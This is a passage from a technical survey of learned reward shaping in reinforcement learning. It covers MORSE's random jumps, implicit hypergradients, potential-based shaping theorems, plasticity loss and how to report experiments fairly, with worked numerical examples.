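3. At longer intervals, the program checks whether the success rate P has stopped improving. If so, the outer loop jumps with probability 1 − P.
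4. To jump, it draws about 1,000 random sets of weights and picks one, favouring those least like the weights it has already tried.
5. The program resets the policy network and the last layer of the critic, and training continues with the new weights.

A stalled run with no successes always jumps, while a stalled run with 90% success jumps at one check in ten. To measure novelty, MORSE trains a network to match the output of a fixed random network on the weights tried so far. The prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar weights.

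### Why the timing of resets matters

Xie and colleagues tested the jumps separately by replacing policy training with a known function of two weights. They used 30 functions, each with values from 0 to 1, and ran ten searches of 100 steps on each. The average scores were:

| Search method | Sparse peaks | Smooth polynomials | Random networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.200 | 0.832 | 0.945 | 0.659 |
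| Jump after every 10 updates | 0.102 | 0.690 | 0.695 | 0.496 |
| MORSE | 0.873 | 0.799 | 0.946 | 0.873 |
| MORSE with random jumps | 0.701 | 0.872 | 0.946 | 0.840 |
| MORSE with CMA-ES choosing the jumps | 0.801 | 0.698 | 0.932 | 0.810 |

Periodic resets helped in cartpole but made the search worse here, apparently because they abandon peaks the search has already found. Suppose a search from a random starting point finds a peak with probability 0.2. At least one of ten such searches then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. A method that stops jumping once it does well keeps that peak, but under a fixed schedule only the last search counts, and its chance of success is still 0.2. These figures are close to the measured 0.873 for MORSE and 0.200 for a single search. The fixed schedule did even worse than 0.2, perhaps because ten updates were often too few to climb a peak.

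Most resets in cartpole discarded little progress, because gradient updates alone usually failed. The resets also changed only the weights, so the policy could keep what it had learned. On the synthetic functions, however, the score depends entirely on the current weights. Saving the best weights and policy found so far would remove much of the harm from periodic resets in both settings.

The table also shows that the timing of the jumps matters more than their direction, since random jumps scored almost as well as novel ones overall. MORSE's whole advantage over gradient updates comes from the functions with sparse peaks.

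### MORSE on eight robot tasks

The main experiments used eight simulated tasks with up to nine heuristics. An episode counts as a success only if it meets every condition:

| Task | Heuristics | Conditions for success |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | Run far enough with limited effort |
| Hopper | 3 | Hop far enough with limited effort |
| Walker2d | 3 | Walk far enough with limited effort |
| Quadcopter | 3 | Get close to a target without excessive speed or spin |
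| Robot dog, simplified | 2 | Follow a commanded velocity without jerky actions |
| Robot dog, full | 9 | Same as the simplified version |
| Robot arm, reaching | 4 | Match a target position and orientation smoothly |
| Robot arm, lifting | 5 | Bring a cube close to its target without jerky actions |

Over eight runs per method, MORSE did better than gradient updates alone on all eight tasks and about as well as weights tuned by an expert. For HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, Xie and colleagues also widened the range allowed for each weight from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. Gradient updates alone then did much worse, while MORSE remained stable.

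Xie and colleagues implemented the gradient-only baseline themselves. They call it equivalent to BARFI, but it trains the robots with PPO instead of REINFORCE and learns only weights, without BARFI's free reward term or learned discount factor. The results therefore support adding jumps to this implementation more than they count against BARFI itself. For the three MuJoCo tasks, they set the success thresholds so that a policy trained with the default weights would succeed more than 90% of the time, which guarantees that good weights exist.

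They then removed one component of MORSE at a time on the three MuJoCo tasks with the wide range:

- **Without gradient updates**, MORSE did worse, so the jumps don't replace the hypergradient.
- **With jumps at fixed intervals**, the outer loop also left good weights, and final performance fell.
- **With random instead of novel weights**, results changed little on Hopper, where many weights work, but the search was slower on Walker2d.
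- **Without resetting the policy**, the agent adapted poorly to the new reward.

Replacing the implicit hypergradient with a meta-gradient made little difference when there were no jumps. Xie and colleagues think that both versions got stuck in local optima.

They also tested whether the learned weights would work under harder conditions. They ran MORSE eight times on the quadcopter task with only the target varying, then used each resulting set of weights to train new policies while the robot's mass and starting pose varied too. These policies did about as well as policies trained with the expert's weights. Searching for weights in the simpler version first avoids a search in which every training run is slow.

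### Hypergradients taken before the policy has settled

Stopping the inner loop too early can reverse the sign of the implicit hypergradient as well as change its size. In the two-action example with z = 1 and τ = 0.5, suppose the agent starts out choosing A 90% of the time. Training on the misleading reward lowers this to 11.9%. Applying the formula along the way gives:

| Probability of A | Second derivative H | Estimated hypergradient |
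|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
| 0.69 | 0.007 | 13 |
| 0.68 | −0.0009 | −101 |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | −1.0 |
| 0.30 | −0.153 | −0.57 |
| 0.119 (optimum) | −0.0525 | −0.42 |

At p = 0.9, the estimate has the wrong sign, so the outer loop would increase the bonus for the wrong action. Between p = 0.69 and p = 0.68, the second derivative passes through zero, and the estimate becomes enormous and changes sign. A short Neumann series is safer at p = 0.9, where five terms with η = 1 give −0.10, which at least has the right sign.

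A large inner gradient or positive curvature indicates that the policy hasn't settled. The designer can also double the number of inner updates once and compute the hypergradient again. If its direction changes substantially, the inner loop was too short.

Xie and colleagues advise letting the policy converge before any outer update or jump, and skipping the update if the Neumann series diverges. They also recommend slow outer updates, especially early in training. In their tests on the three MuJoCo robots, the interval between jumps mattered much more than the outer learning rate. If the interval was too short, MORSE rejected promising weights before the policy had adapted to them, an error similar to short-horizon bias. If it was too long, MORSE could try only a few sets of weights. The lifting task ran for 5,000 epochs with a check every 500, enough for about ten sets.

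This advice has a limit because, in the step-ratio calculation, a slow outer loop without an entropy bonus could leave the policy permanently on the wrong action. When MORSE jumps, it also resets the policy, which reduces this risk. A method without resets needs another way to keep the policy responsive.

### Exploding hypergradients

Even at the optimum, the hypergradient can be too large to use because the inner objective is nearly flat in some direction or because the reward has penalties of very different sizes.

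In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) measured such explosions in a related problem, where a leader configures an environment and a follower learns to maximise its own reward in it. In their hardest test, the leader sets the insulation and airflow of an eight-zone building, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. The follower's reward penalises temperature errors in one office with a weight of 30, compared with 8 or less elsewhere. That office has no heating or cooling of its own, so the follower can control its temperature only through neighbouring zones.

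The hypergradient had a length of about 1,000 with the follower's exact reward, and about 10 million with a reward inferred once from the follower's behaviour. All methods clipped the gradient to a length of at most 1, but clipping doesn't correct its direction. If one part of a gradient has length 1,000 and another has length 1, clipping the whole to length 1 shrinks the smaller part to about 0.001. Here the part that accounts for the follower's response was so large that the direct effect of the leader's settings contributed almost nothing to the clipped gradient.

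Kusaka and colleagues' method, RE-HG, infers the follower's reward again after every change to the building. Some directions in reward space hardly affect the observed behaviour and appear as small eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. RE-HG discards the directions whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold and combines the rest with its earlier estimates. This kept the length of the hypergradient at around 10. The leader's return was −130, compared with −171 for the best exact-reward run with a retuned learning rate or a different clipping rule. Scaling down the follower's part of the gradient raised the exact-reward result only to −154.

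Combining the estimates also addresses a problem specific to this setting. When the leader changes how the environment works, the hypergradient is biased by potential terms that can't be inferred from behaviour. Kusaka and colleagues prove that combining estimates from sufficiently varied environments removes this bias when rewards are linear in known features. They support the effect on explosions with experiments, not a proof.

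A designer who learns a shaping reward already knows the reward the agent trains on, so most of RE-HG is unnecessary. The explosion still matters because it also occurred with the exact reward. It became milder when Kusaka and colleagues lowered the largest penalty from 30 to 20 or 10, which suggests putting the heuristics on comparable scales before trying anything more complicated.

A similar truncation can be applied to the Hessian in implicit differentiation. Suppose the true policy gradient is 1 in each of two directions, and the curvatures are −1 and −0.001. The product of −H⁻¹ and this gradient is then:

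| Treatment | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
| Clip to length 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to the size of each curvature | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| Drop curvatures smaller than 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Clipping almost eliminates the steep direction. Adding a constant to the curvature, as a penalty on the policy parameters does, keeps both directions but changes their relative weight. Truncation removes the flat direction. This is right if the curvature measured in that direction is mostly estimation error, but wrong if the policy responds strongly along it.

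Kusaka and colleagues also tested followers that responded too weakly. When responses were 35% too weak, RE-HG achieved a return of −100, while the exact-reward method stayed near −153. The exact-reward method assumed an optimal follower, whereas RE-HG fitted its estimate to the follower's observed behaviour. So knowing the reward exactly is not enough if the policy never reaches the assumed optimum.

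### A policy too certain to respond

A policy that has almost stopped exploring can fail to adapt after the outer loop corrects the reward. In the two-action example without an entropy bonus, suppose the outer loop removes the misleading bonus by setting z to 0. With a step size of 1, a policy at p = 0.01 needs about 110 updates to return to p = 0.5, and a policy at p = 0.001 needs about 1,000. If the outer loop evaluates the new reward after 50 updates, a good correction will appear to have had little effect.

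With continuous actions, the same loss of exploration causes a different problem. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with Gaussian policies, which draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². A typical action a lies about σ from the mean, so the derivative has a magnitude of about 1/σ, which grows as σ shrinks.

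Under some conditions on the averages involved, the gradient provably grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and the largest curvature at least in proportion to 1/σ². At these rates, reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the gradient about 10 times as large and the curvature about 100 times as large. A learning rate that was stable before can then be far too high. The curvature also becomes concentrated in relatively few directions, which makes the implicit hypergradient harder to compute.

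Grieco and colleagues link a small σ to loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn a new objective. The sign to look for is low entropy, or a small σ, while the true return is still poor. A stronger entropy bonus or a minimum value for σ can prevent this, and resetting the policy can reverse it. They also suggest lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ², which stabilises the updates but doesn't restore exploration.

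Resets may be most useful early on. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that critics lost plasticity fastest at the very start of training on two robot tasks with noisy observations. When the critics were reset periodically, they lost less plasticity after later resets.

### Critics and stored data that lag behind the reward

Many algorithms reuse experience from a replay buffer, which usually stores a reward with each action. When φ changes, those stored rewards are out of date. If z falls from 1 to 0.25 in the two-action example, the shaped reward for B should fall from 2 to 0.5, below the reward of 1 for A. But if only 10% of the stored samples of B are new, their average reward is still 1.85, so the critic still ranks B above A. The ranking changes only when new samples make up more than two thirds of those stored for B.

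The remedy is to store the true reward and each heuristic separately and compute the shaped reward with the current φ. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns a reward from people's comparisons, recalculates every reward in the buffer after each change to the reward model. This step alone significantly improved performance on a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk.

Recalculated rewards don't immediately correct the critic, whose values still reflect the old reward. One solution is a critic with a separate output for the true reward and for each heuristic, which Xie and colleagues used in their MuJoCo experiments. If the weights are the same in every state, the shaped value of a policy is the weighted sum of these outputs:

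Q̃(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + φ₁Q₁(s, a) + … + φₖQₖ(s, a)

Here Q₀ is the value of the true reward, and Qᵢ is the value of heuristic i. A change in φ then immediately updates the critic for the current policy. If the weights vary between states, the sum is only approximate, because later rewards are multiplied by the weights of later states.

Bahrpeyma points out that the critic's target keeps moving even when rewards are recalculated perfectly. Changing the reward only between longer training phases gives the critic time to adapt. Clearing the buffer at each change removes the old rewards but also discards data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled comparison of these options. Algorithms that use only fresh data avoid stale stored rewards, but their critics can still lag behind the changing reward.

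When a return adds up several recorded rewards, they should all come from the same version of φ. Reward normalisation can also lag behind changes in the scale of the rewards. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. If each new batch contributes 1% to that estimate, it takes about 70 batches to adjust halfway to a new scale. A large shaping reward can shrink the normalised true reward until it has little effect, so Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two rewards separately and, where useful, normalising them separately.

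When the critic lags, its prediction error jumps after every outer update and hasn't fallen back by the next one. The simplest remedy is to make more critic updates before changing φ again.

### No signal from the true reward

As Devidze notes, LIRPG can't update its learned reward until the agent has found some true reward. If one episode in 1,000 succeeds, 98% of batches of 20 episodes contain no success. The outer gradient is then zero, as it would be at a good optimum, so the designer also has to record the number of successes to tell the two cases apart.

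Larger batches help if successes are rare. If the agent never succeeds, it needs a source of exploration that doesn't depend on the outer gradient, such as Devidze's bonus for rarely visited states or an initial period of training on the heuristics. Partial credit in the outer score also gives a signal, but it changes what the outer loop optimises. MORSE's jumps don't need a gradient either, so they continue when every episode fails, although the outer score then can't guide them.

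### What to log at each outer step

The following measurements distinguish most of these failures:

| Measurement | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| True and shaped returns, separately | Shaped return rises while true return falls | Restore the last good φ and policy |
| Scoring episodes with any true reward | None or almost none | Add exploration or use larger batches |
| Shaping parameters | They stop moving while the true return is low | Restart from other weights |
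| Hypergradient length | A sudden tenfold increase | Skip the update, then check the scales and curvature |
| Hypergradients from two halves of the data | They point in different directions | Collect more data |
| Inner gradient and Neumann terms | Gradient still large, or terms growing | Train the policy longer |
| Policy entropy or σ | Near zero while the true return is low | Strengthen the entropy bonus or reset the policy |
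| Critic error | No recovery before the next outer step | Recalculate stored rewards and update the critic more |

The program should also save φ and the policy at every outer step, so that a designer can return to good weights after a failed jump and check where training went wrong.

### Baselines, seeds and environment steps

A learned shaping reward should beat several simpler alternatives:

- **True reward only** shows whether shaping helps at all.
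- **Plain addition** of the heuristics shows whether the outer loop improves on them.
- **The best fixed weight**, found with the same total budget, shows whether a simple search would have been enough.
- **Random weights** show how much of the gain comes merely from trying different rewards, as in the joint searches by Dierkes and colleagues.
- **The final shaping, held fixed** while new policies train from scratch, shows whether the benefit lies in the learned reward or in changing it during training.

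Bahrpeyma recommends the last of these comparisons, along with equal tuning budgets and a test with a deliberately misleading heuristic.

The number of runs depends on the variation between seeds, the numbers that initialise each run's random choices. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of seeds per method is about

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

where σ is now the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. With the variation measured in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, a gain of 5 percentage points needs about 16 seeds per method, 3 points need 44 and 2 points need 99. Variation between checkpoints of one run is not a substitute for σ. If each cartpole run in the MORSE paper had ended in either complete success or complete failure, confirming the difference between 30%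 and 50% would have taken about 90 runs per method.

Five runs are rarely enough for a reliable comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study of Atari games in which comparing averages from five runs produced false positives more than half the time. The study recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. Ranking many algorithms reliably can take hundreds or thousands of seeds per task, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking. For comparing two rewards on one task, 10 to 20 seeds are often enough if the expected difference is large.

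A fair comparison counts every environment step that influences either loop. This includes warm-up, scoring episodes, training on weights that the outer loop later abandons, and all runs used for tuning. If an alternating run uses 5 million steps for training and 5 million for scoring, an agent trained on the true reward alone should get 10 million. Episodes that measure performance for the final report don't count if they don't affect training or the choice of policy.

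*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is an example of clear reporting. It compares all methods at the same number of steps, excludes results from beyond that budget, and treats ten separately trained runs, not episodes or checkpoints, as the independent measurements. Reports on bi-level methods should also include processor time, because Hessian products and extra critic updates require computation without using any environment steps.

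## Shaping that cannot change the best policy

An outer loop that can choose any shaping reward can make the wrong behaviour optimal. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the best policy is the same for every potential Φ. For the same reason, a gradient-based outer loop gets almost no signal for learning Φ.

### Why the shaping cancels out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on, and ends in sₙ. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

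[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

For example, take three states X, Y and Z. The agent starts in X, and the episode ends in Z. Going from X straight to Z has a true reward of 1, going from Y to Z has a reward of 2, and moves between X and Y have no reward. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 3 for X, 5 for Y and 0 for Z. The shaping reward is then −3 from X to Z, 1.5 from X to Y, −2.3 from Y to X and −5 from Y to Z:

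| Route | True return | Discounted shaping | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| X, Y, Z | 1.8 | −3 | −1.2 |
| X, Y, X, Z | 0.81 | −3 | −2.19 |

Every route loses 3, the potential of the starting state, so their order doesn't change. The same calculation works from any later state. For every policy, the shaped value of an action is therefore

Q̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The last term doesn't depend on the action, so the ranking of actions stays the same. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.1 short of the best true return.

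### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward F(s, a, s′) doesn't have the potential-based form, then there is a task with the same states and actions in which F makes a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the transitions or the true reward can therefore rely only on potential-based shaping to preserve the optimal policy. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse, because it rests on an assumption about which transitions are possible.

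Shaping rewards that do not come from a potential can also be harmless in a particular task. The two-action example has only one state in which the agent chooses, so a potential must change the rewards of A and B equally. A bonus of 0.5 for B breaks this rule, but A remains the better action. The outer loop could find such a bonus by experiment, but no theorem would guarantee beforehand that it was safe.

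### Conditions that are easy to break

**The final potential must be zero.** *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, entering the first adds 900 to the shaped return and entering the second adds 109, so the agent prefers the wrong one.

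Even with a single goal, a non-zero final potential can change the best policy when γ is below 1. For example, if γ is 0.9, reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and the goal's potential is −20, then arriving adds 10 − 18 = −8, so the agent does better by never arriving.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends. That state keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ's earlier proposal, to leave out the last shaping reward, doesn't work because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum.

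**Time limits create extra final states.** An episode cut off after a fixed number of steps can end in any state. At γ = 0.99, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is 37% of the final potential after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Setting the final potential to zero removes this term. But if a critic estimates the rewards beyond the time limit, the final potential must be kept, because an accurate critic for the shaped reward already includes −Φ(sₙ), which cancels it.

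**The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the agent.** If a designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the result equals the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99, the agent then receives an extra reward of 1 for every step it spends in a state with a potential of 100. BARFI's outer loop changes the discount factor during training, so a potential-based shaping reward added to BARFI would have to use the current value. Shaping would then preserve the best policy for that discount factor, which may differ from the best policy for the original one.

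**Undiscounted tasks must end.** At γ = 1, the theorem in Klassen's slides assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state.

**The program must not clip the rewards.** Many programs limit each reward to between −1 and 1. In the three-state example, this changes the reward for going from X to Y to 1 and the reward for returning to −1. Going back and forth forever is then worth 0.53, compared with 0.1 for the best route to Z, so the agent never finishes, even though the designer chose a valid potential.

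### Potentials that change during training

An outer loop that learns a potential changes it while the agent is still training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case by giving the potential a time index:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The terms still cancel, because the value added when the agent arrives in a state is the same value subtracted when it leaves. The policy can therefore converge while the potential is still changing.

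Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never stop changing. An agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time it entered a state, the program drew a new potential at random between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the shortest route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping.

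A program can easily break the time-indexed form by computing each shaping reward with the latest potentials. Suppose the outer loop raises a state's potential from 5 to 8 while the agent is in that state. The agent received γ × 5 on arrival but loses 8 on leaving, so the terms no longer cancel. The simplest solution is to change φ only between episodes.

After the potential changes, the critic's values still include the old −Φ(s). The program can correct them by adding the old potential and subtracting the new one in every state. Without this correction, the ranking of actions can be wrong for a while. Devlin and Kudenko point out that, for a single agent, this affects only exploration, provided that the learning algorithm converges. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between the speed of changes to the potential and the stability of learning as an open question.

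The guarantee is weaker with several learning agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a coordination game for two agents, Devlin and Kudenko found that unshaped agents learned the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time and that agents with random potentials learned it more often.

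### Arbitrary bonuses in the form of potentials

Designers often want to reward an action rather than a state, which is awkward to do with a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) considers a potential Φ(s, a) that also depends on the action. If an expert sets it to 1 for a good action and 0 everywhere else, the shaping reward for that action is usually 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages it.

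Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), works backwards from the bonus f(s, a) that the expert wants to give. Alongside the policy, it learns a second value function Φ(s, a) for the reward −f. Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

equals f(s, a) on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy stays the same if Φ starts at zero. They tested DPBA on a grid of 400 squares, with a bonus for moving right or down towards the goal. An agent that received the bonus directly got worse over time, because it learned to collect the bonus in a loop. The DPBA agent learned faster than an agent without shaping.

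*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified an error in the argument, which a reviewer of the BiPaRS paper also raised. The shaped value of an action differs from its true value by the current Φ(s, a), not by Φ's starting value of zero. Since Φ now depends on the action, this difference can change how the actions rank.

The two-action example shows why. To give B a bonus of 2, DPBA learns Φ = −2 for B and 0 for A. The episode ends after the action, so the shaping reward is 2 for B and 0 for A. The shaped rewards are 2 for B and 1 for A, the same as if the designer had added the bonus directly. A method that reproduces an arbitrary bonus on average also reproduces the bonus's effect on the best policy.

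Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the failure on a grid of four squares, with a bonus for moving away from the goal. DPBA didn't converge to the best policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 50%. Adding the current Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action restored the guarantee. In the two-action example, the correction gives values of 1 for A and 0 for B. But it removes the advice, and with a helpful bonus, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without shaping.

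Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) instead leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its values from the true reward and adds the advice only when it chooses an action, with a weight that falls steadily to zero. PIES sped up learning on the 400-square grid and on cartpole. On the small grid, the best setting phased out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, so the designer still benefits from knowing how good the advice is.

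### Why the outer gradient is zero

Let the potential Φ(s; φ) have adjustable parameters, and suppose the agent updates its policy from the returns of whole episodes. By the telescoping sum, the shaped return from step t on is the true return minus Φ(sₜ; φ). Putting this into the one-update formula that Hu and colleagues use gives the effect of φ on the new policy parameters:

D = −α Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) · ∇Φ(sₜ; φ)

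The first ∇ is with respect to θ and the second with respect to φ. In any state, the average of ∇log π over actions drawn from the policy is zero, because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The average of D is therefore also zero. If the inner loop follows the exact policy gradient, φ has no effect on the update, so the one-step meta-gradient is zero.

In the proof by Gupta and colleagues mentioned earlier, the potential acts as a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from each return and that depends only on the state. It can therefore change the variance of the update but not its average.

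The implicit hypergradient is zero too, because the potential doesn't move the inner optimum, even with an entropy bonus, as Skalse and colleagues proved.

With sampled updates, a small effect remains. In the two-action example, let b be the potential of the state in which the agent chooses. The shaped rewards are 1 − b for A and −b for B. Starting from p = 0.5, with a step size of 1 and one sampled action, the results are:

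| Potential b | New logit after A | New logit after B | Average logit | Average true return after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.561 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.502 |

The average logit is the same in every row. At b = 0.5, both samples lead to the same update, so the noise disappears, but the true return hardly improves. At b = 10, a single sample makes the policy almost deterministic, and half of the time it settles on the wrong action. Here the potential reduces the variance when b is between 0 and 1 and increases it outside that range. The optimal value of the state is 1, so even a perfect estimate of it does not reduce the variance at this point.

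At b = 0, the exact meta-gradient is 0.004, compared with −0.123 for the weight z on the misleading bonus. With small steps, the remaining effect shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step size, so the outer loop needs a lot of data to detect it.

The problem gets worse if the outer loop estimates the true policy gradient from the same sampled action, as LIRPG does with whole episodes. The average meta-gradient at b = 0 then becomes −0.12, which has the wrong sign and is about 30 times too large, because the same random choice affects both factors in the product. Larger batches shrink the true effect and the error at about the same rate, so the fix is to use separate episodes for the outer score.

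### How a potential can still help

A potential can speed up learning when the agent doesn't use full returns. Many algorithms add up only a few rewards and use a critic to estimate the rest. In the three-state example, suppose the critic starts at zero and the agent uses only one reward. Without shaping, it sees a reward of 1 for going from X to Z and 0 for going from X to Y, so it prefers the worse route. Raising the potential of Y by 1 adds 0.9 to the reward for going there, and the matching deduction comes only when the agent leaves Y.

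The outer gradient is no longer zero either. Suppose the agent chooses each move from X with probability 0.5 and always continues from Y to Z, and all potentials start at zero. With a step size of 1, the one-step meta-gradient for the potential of Y is 0.044, compared with zero when using full returns. The advantage lasts only until the critic has learned the shaped values, because its estimate for Y then falls by as much as the potential rises.

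*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes this effect exactly for Q-learning by comparing two agents. One receives potential-based shaping, and the other instead starts with a value for each action in state s that is higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two agents change their values by the same amounts at every step. If they choose actions based on the differences between values, as most algorithms do, they also behave identically.

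With a table of values, a designer can therefore set the initial values instead of using shaping. The result also covers Sarsa and similar algorithms, but only for a fixed potential, because initial values cannot reproduce later changes to the potential, as Devlin and Kudenko note.

The equivalence also explains why two potentials with the same shape can have very different effects. Adding 100 to the potential of every state except the final one raises all initial values by 100. The agent then expects more than it gets from each action it tries, so it keeps trying others. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic tasks with a goal, such optimistic values let an agent find the goal in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the task, whereas the number can grow exponentially if the values are too low.

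These effects all concern the speed of learning, so an outer loop for potentials should be scored on learning speed. One option is to use the average true return over a whole training run from scratch. The gradient through one update captures little of this average, but the search methods described earlier can use it directly as a score.

### Learning a potential from many tasks

Klassen's slides suggest the optimal value function as a potential. In the three-state example, the optimal values are 1.8 for X, 2 for Y and 0 for Z. Used as potentials, they give these shaped rewards:

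| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0 | 0 |
| X to Z | 1 | −0.8 |
| Y to Z | 2 | 0 |
| Y to X | 0 | −0.38 |

The shaped reward is 0 for the best move in each state and negative for every other move, so an agent can now find the best policy by looking only one step ahead. It still makes the right choices if the potentials of X and Y are each wrong by up to 0.42. Larger errors can mislead it at first, but they don't change the best policy, so further training can correct its choices.

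Finding the optimal values means solving the task, so finding them just to shape the reward for that same task would be pointless. A designer with many related tasks can learn a potential on some of them and use it on the others. Gupta and colleagues cite *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) as an example of this approach. If learning the potential takes 50 million steps and using it saves a million steps on each new task, it takes 50 new tasks to recover the steps spent on learning it.

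In this setting, the program can fit the potential directly to the values that agents have learned on the earlier tasks, without a meta-gradient through a policy update. If a new task turns out to be different, a poor potential can slow down learning, but by the theorem it can't make the wrong policy optimal.

### Bonuses that depend on the past

Exploration bonuses, such as Devidze's bonus for rarely visited states, depend on what the agent has done before, so the original theorem, which covers only functions of the current state, doesn't apply to them. The telescoping sum can be extended to them because it only requires that the amount added when the agent arrives at a state be subtracted when it leaves. The potential can therefore depend on the whole history up to that point.

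If γ = 1 and the potential is the sum of all bonuses so far, each shaping reward equals the latest bonus. The potential has to be zero at the end of the episode, so the last step subtracts the whole sum. An agent that has collected three bonuses of 1 loses 3. With discounting, the deduction grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of 2.7 if the episode ends on the hundredth.

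This keeps the best policy unchanged for any bonus, but it has the same weakness as other potentials. An agent that learns from full returns counts each bonus together with the later deduction that cancels it, so the bonus doesn't change the average update. An agent with a critic responds to the bonus first and learns about the deduction later. The critic can predict the deduction exactly only if its input includes the running total, which the ordinary state usually omits.

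### Are potentials too weak to be useful?

Gupta and colleagues argue from the baseline result that potentials offer too little to rely on. In the BARFI experiments, two of the three poor results for potential-style shaping came from heuristics that depended on the action, so those two results don't test the original theorem.

The test that used the car's speed as the potential was valid, and its poor result is evidence against using potentials with agents that learn from full returns. It is only weak evidence about agents with critics and short returns, for which the potential would act like a set of initial values.

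Results from robotics are mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compares potential-based and direct shaping on a simulated humanoid, cites earlier work in which potentials sped up learning to walk on a simpler two-legged robot, though the gain depended strongly on the quality of the reference movements. On the humanoid, potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the results were much less sensitive to the scale of the shaping rewards. A designer who can do only a few training runs may value this more than faster learning, because a badly chosen scale does less damage.

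## Keeping freely learned shaping true to the goal

A learned potential can't change the best policy, but a free learned reward can make almost any policy the best one. Only the outer loop keeps it true to the goal, by lowering the score of shaping that leads the policy astray. This works under five conditions:

- The outer score is the true return and not a stand-in for it.
- The policy that the outer loop scores is close to the inner optimum.
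- If several policies are inner optima, the designer knows which one training will produce.
- Some setting of φ leads to a good policy.
- The scoring episodes represent real use.

### What fails without them

Suppose the outer score in the two-action example wrongly gives B 1.5 instead of 0. A policy that picks A with probability p then scores p + 1.5(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0. A perfect outer loop raises z above 0.5 and produces an agent that always picks B, which scores 1.5 but has a true return of 0. A poor outer loop that left z at 0.3 would have produced an agent that picks A. This problem did not arise in the tests where BiPaRS and BARFI overcame harmful heuristics, because the simulator supplied the true reward.

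Small errors in the score do limited harm. If the score is within e of the true return for every policy under comparison, the policy with the highest score has a true return at most 2e below the best among them. But the score has to be this accurate for the policies that the outer loop will find later, where a learned score is least reliable. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy far worse than the best one, mainly because training moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data.

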